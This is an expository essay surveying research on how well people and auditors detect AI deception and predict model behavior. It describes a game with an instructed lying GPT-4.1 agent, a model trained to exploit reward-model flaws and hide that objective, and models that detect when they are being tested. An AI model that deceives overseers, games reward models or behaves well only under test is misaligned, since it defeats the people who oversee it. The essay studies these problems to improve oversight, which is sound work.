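*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detective game about AI deception that ran for three days at an Italian science festival. The player reads about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account, and questions two AI agents about it. Both agents run on GPT-4.1. One is instructed to answer truthfully, while the other is guilty and allowed to lie. The player can ask each agent up to four questions before deciding which one to shut off.

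Players picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. With that many games, the true rate is probably between 52% and 61%, so people did a little better than guessing. They did about as well as people do with human liars. Bond and DePaulo's average implies an AUC of .57, which means people would pick the liar out of a pair 57% of the time.

Asking more questions didn't help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. Accuracy was lower in games where the player accused the agent (50.6%) than in games without an accusation (60.2%). The accusation may have given the agent a chance to deny it convincingly, or players who made one may already have made up their minds.

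The transcripts contained clues that most players missed. The deceptive agent answered with a question three times as often as the truthful one, and it used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17% for the truthful agent. A simple statistical classifier that counted such features picked out the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time.

Candussio and colleagues treat the gap of 19 points as their main finding, but the classifier had the advantage of learning from about 330 finished games in which the right answer was known. The players had no training beyond the rules. Nobody could have known beforehand that this model's questions would give it away in these stories. A player who had studied a few hundred transcripts might have done as well. The clues may also be useless for judging another model, or the same model with different instructions.

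### Predicting what a model will do

An overseer doesn't always need to catch a lie, since predicting how a system will behave might be enough. Many systems explain their behavior, which should make it easier to predict.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 participants predict its answers. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. They predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

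With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra confidence may come from seeing the questions again, since the explanation always came second. Even so, the explanations evidently raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy, as living together did with the college roommates.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, and misled when it was convincing but irrelevant. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Predictions were worst when the new question reversed an assumption of the old one. In those cases, people were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from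 guessing.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may feel that they are watching the model think. Mosh Levy, Zohar Elyoseph and Yoav Goldberg tested how well people follow such texts in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025). To find which steps influenced a later one, they changed the text and observed what the model wrote next. People asked to pick the influential step were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where readers largely agreed, the majority's choice was right only 42% of the time. Readers seem to share an idea of how the argument should run, and asking more readers wouldn't correct it.

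People also expect a model's abilities to be related in the way a person's are. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem, for example, can nearly always do simple arithmetic. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of how people change their expectations about one question after learning whether someone answered another correctly. People's expectations changed in consistent ways, but the models' successes and failures followed different patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its correct answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong.

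People can predict machines well under some conditions. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. They were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met three criteria and 54% for the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

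People could predict an algorithm's rankings only when it ranked by a single idea that came to mind easily and that they rated the same way the algorithm did. The program's complexity made little difference. People could predict the rankings of a neural network that sorted posts by toxicity, but not those of a trivial program that counted commas.

The last criterion comes close to assuming the result, since people will naturally predict an algorithm that makes the same judgments as they do. Some of the algorithms that failed it had random noise added, which nobody could have predicted. The more useful lesson is that projection works on a machine that applies a concept as people do. An overseer doesn't know whether an AI system's aims meet that condition. "Being helpful" comes readily to mind and is a single idea, but she can't assume that the system has learned her idea of it.

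Participants could also predict well with the wrong theory. Only 133 of the 1,250 described their algorithm's rule correctly or nearly so. Others did well with a wrong rule because posts with many likes also tend to have many retweets and views. Similarly, an overseer could predict an AI system's behavior correctly for months by assuming that it tries to help users, when it has actually learned to win high ratings. The two theories lead to the same predictions until the helpful answer is an unpopular one.

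### What counts as an AI system's intention

All this assumes that an AI system can have intentions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet say with confidence which examples of a model's behavior involve an intention.

Strategic deception is the systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Animals can mislead without any such attempt. A stick insect's shape fools birds, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think, and would play differently if he expected something else.

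It is often hard to tell whether a case is more like the opossum or the poker player. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go out as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. The way to find out is to change what the owner believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly not fooled, it has probably just learned a habit.

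Role-play makes a model's intentions even harder to judge. Researchers often get a model to lie by giving it a part in a story. In one test from MASK, a set of prompts for measuring honesty, the model is a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there has been a breach at his facility. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. That reads like fiction, and a novelist isn't lying when a character in the novel lies. When researchers asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

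A prompt may also change what the model takes to be true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even under pressure. But after the MASK stories, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini when told to stop role-playing. A researcher who compared Gemini's claim to be Qwen with what it usually says about itself would score the claim as a lie, although the model may have accepted the prompt as true.

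Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's intentional stance and credit a system with beliefs and desires to the extent that doing so predicts its behavior. An observer who knows any two of a target's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. An animal's desires are fairly obvious, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both in doubt, so its behavior is as ambiguous as the losing chess player's moves. In a pure conversation the model only talks, so the observer has no other actions to compare with its words. The observer has more evidence when a system deletes a file and then reports that the file is safe.

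The objection applies to *RogueAI*. The game's instructions told both agents that the one found guilty would be shut off for good and that survival depended on persuading the detective. The guilty agent was playing its assigned part and probably didn't mean to deceive anyone.

The players had only the agents' words, and words written for a part can mislead just as much as words written with intent. But the game can't show whether a system that deceived people to pursue its own aim would leave the same traces. Such a system might hedge less than GPT-4.1 did. Since nobody has a set of confirmed cases to compare, the 56.6% could be too high or too low as an estimate for such systems.

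### What changes when the target is a machine

The main evidence on how well people read others comes from studies of human targets, and it may not apply directly to people overseeing AI systems. However, people's bad habits in judging each other do seem to carry over to judging AI. Hong and Roth's participants became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate, and Vafa and colleagues' participants expected a model's knowledge to be organized like a person's, which is a kind of projection.

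Projection is riskier with a machine, because nobody has measured how similar its aims are to a person's. The overseer also lacks a base rate. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger can rely on the fact that most people tell the truth most of the time. There is no comparable record of how many AI systems of a given kind turned out to have harmful aims, so an overseer can't say how suspicious to be before looking at the evidence. As the earlier table shows, the same skill at spotting lies produces mostly correct or mostly false accusations depending on the base rate.

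In other respects, AI systems are easier to judge than people. A person remembers a question he has already heard, so his second answer isn't independent of his first. But researchers can put the same question to a thousand fresh copies of a model, changing one detail each time. This is the experiment with the sceptical dog owner, repeated more times than any animal or person would tolerate. What researchers learn about one copy also applies to every other copy of that version given the same instructions.

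Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, can also examine the calculations that produce its answers. One common method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize from these calculations whether the model is being honest. But a probe has to learn from examples that someone has labeled honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that trustworthy labels for strategic deception don't yet exist. A probe that recognizes role-played lies may not recognize strategic deception.

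### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an experiment that avoided the problem of the missing criterion by planting an objective in a model. The researchers taught the model about a list of supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it went on to exploit others on the list that its training had never rewarded. The researchers took this as evidence that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and not just a collection of habits.

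Four teams then looked for anything wrong with the model, without knowing what had been done to it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, as an ordinary user would, and did not find it.

The successful teams combined searches of the training data, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. On its own, the model's habit of putting chocolate in odd places had many possible explanations. The documents about reward models showed what the odd behaviors had in common.

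This is far better than the 54% or 57% that people score when they judge from a few answers, and it fits Levine's advice to look for evidence. But the result comes from only one model and four teams, and the team without access may have failed for other reasons. The teams also knew it was an exercise, so they had reason to expect something to find. If a model picked up an objective by accident, that objective may not be described in documents that an auditor can search. And if a team found nothing in an ordinary model, no one could tell the team whether it had missed something.

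Recent models often detect that they are being tested, so good behavior in repeated tests is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

In an October 2026 review, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe because of misaligned aims. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" as a case for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it was not sure that a higher risk would have come to light.

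METR's reassurance therefore rested mostly on what the models could do, which is easier to test than what they aim to do. A bank can trust a new clerk with the petty cash without knowing much about his character, because he couldn't steal much. This reasoning gets weaker as the clerk gains access to more money, or as models become more capable.
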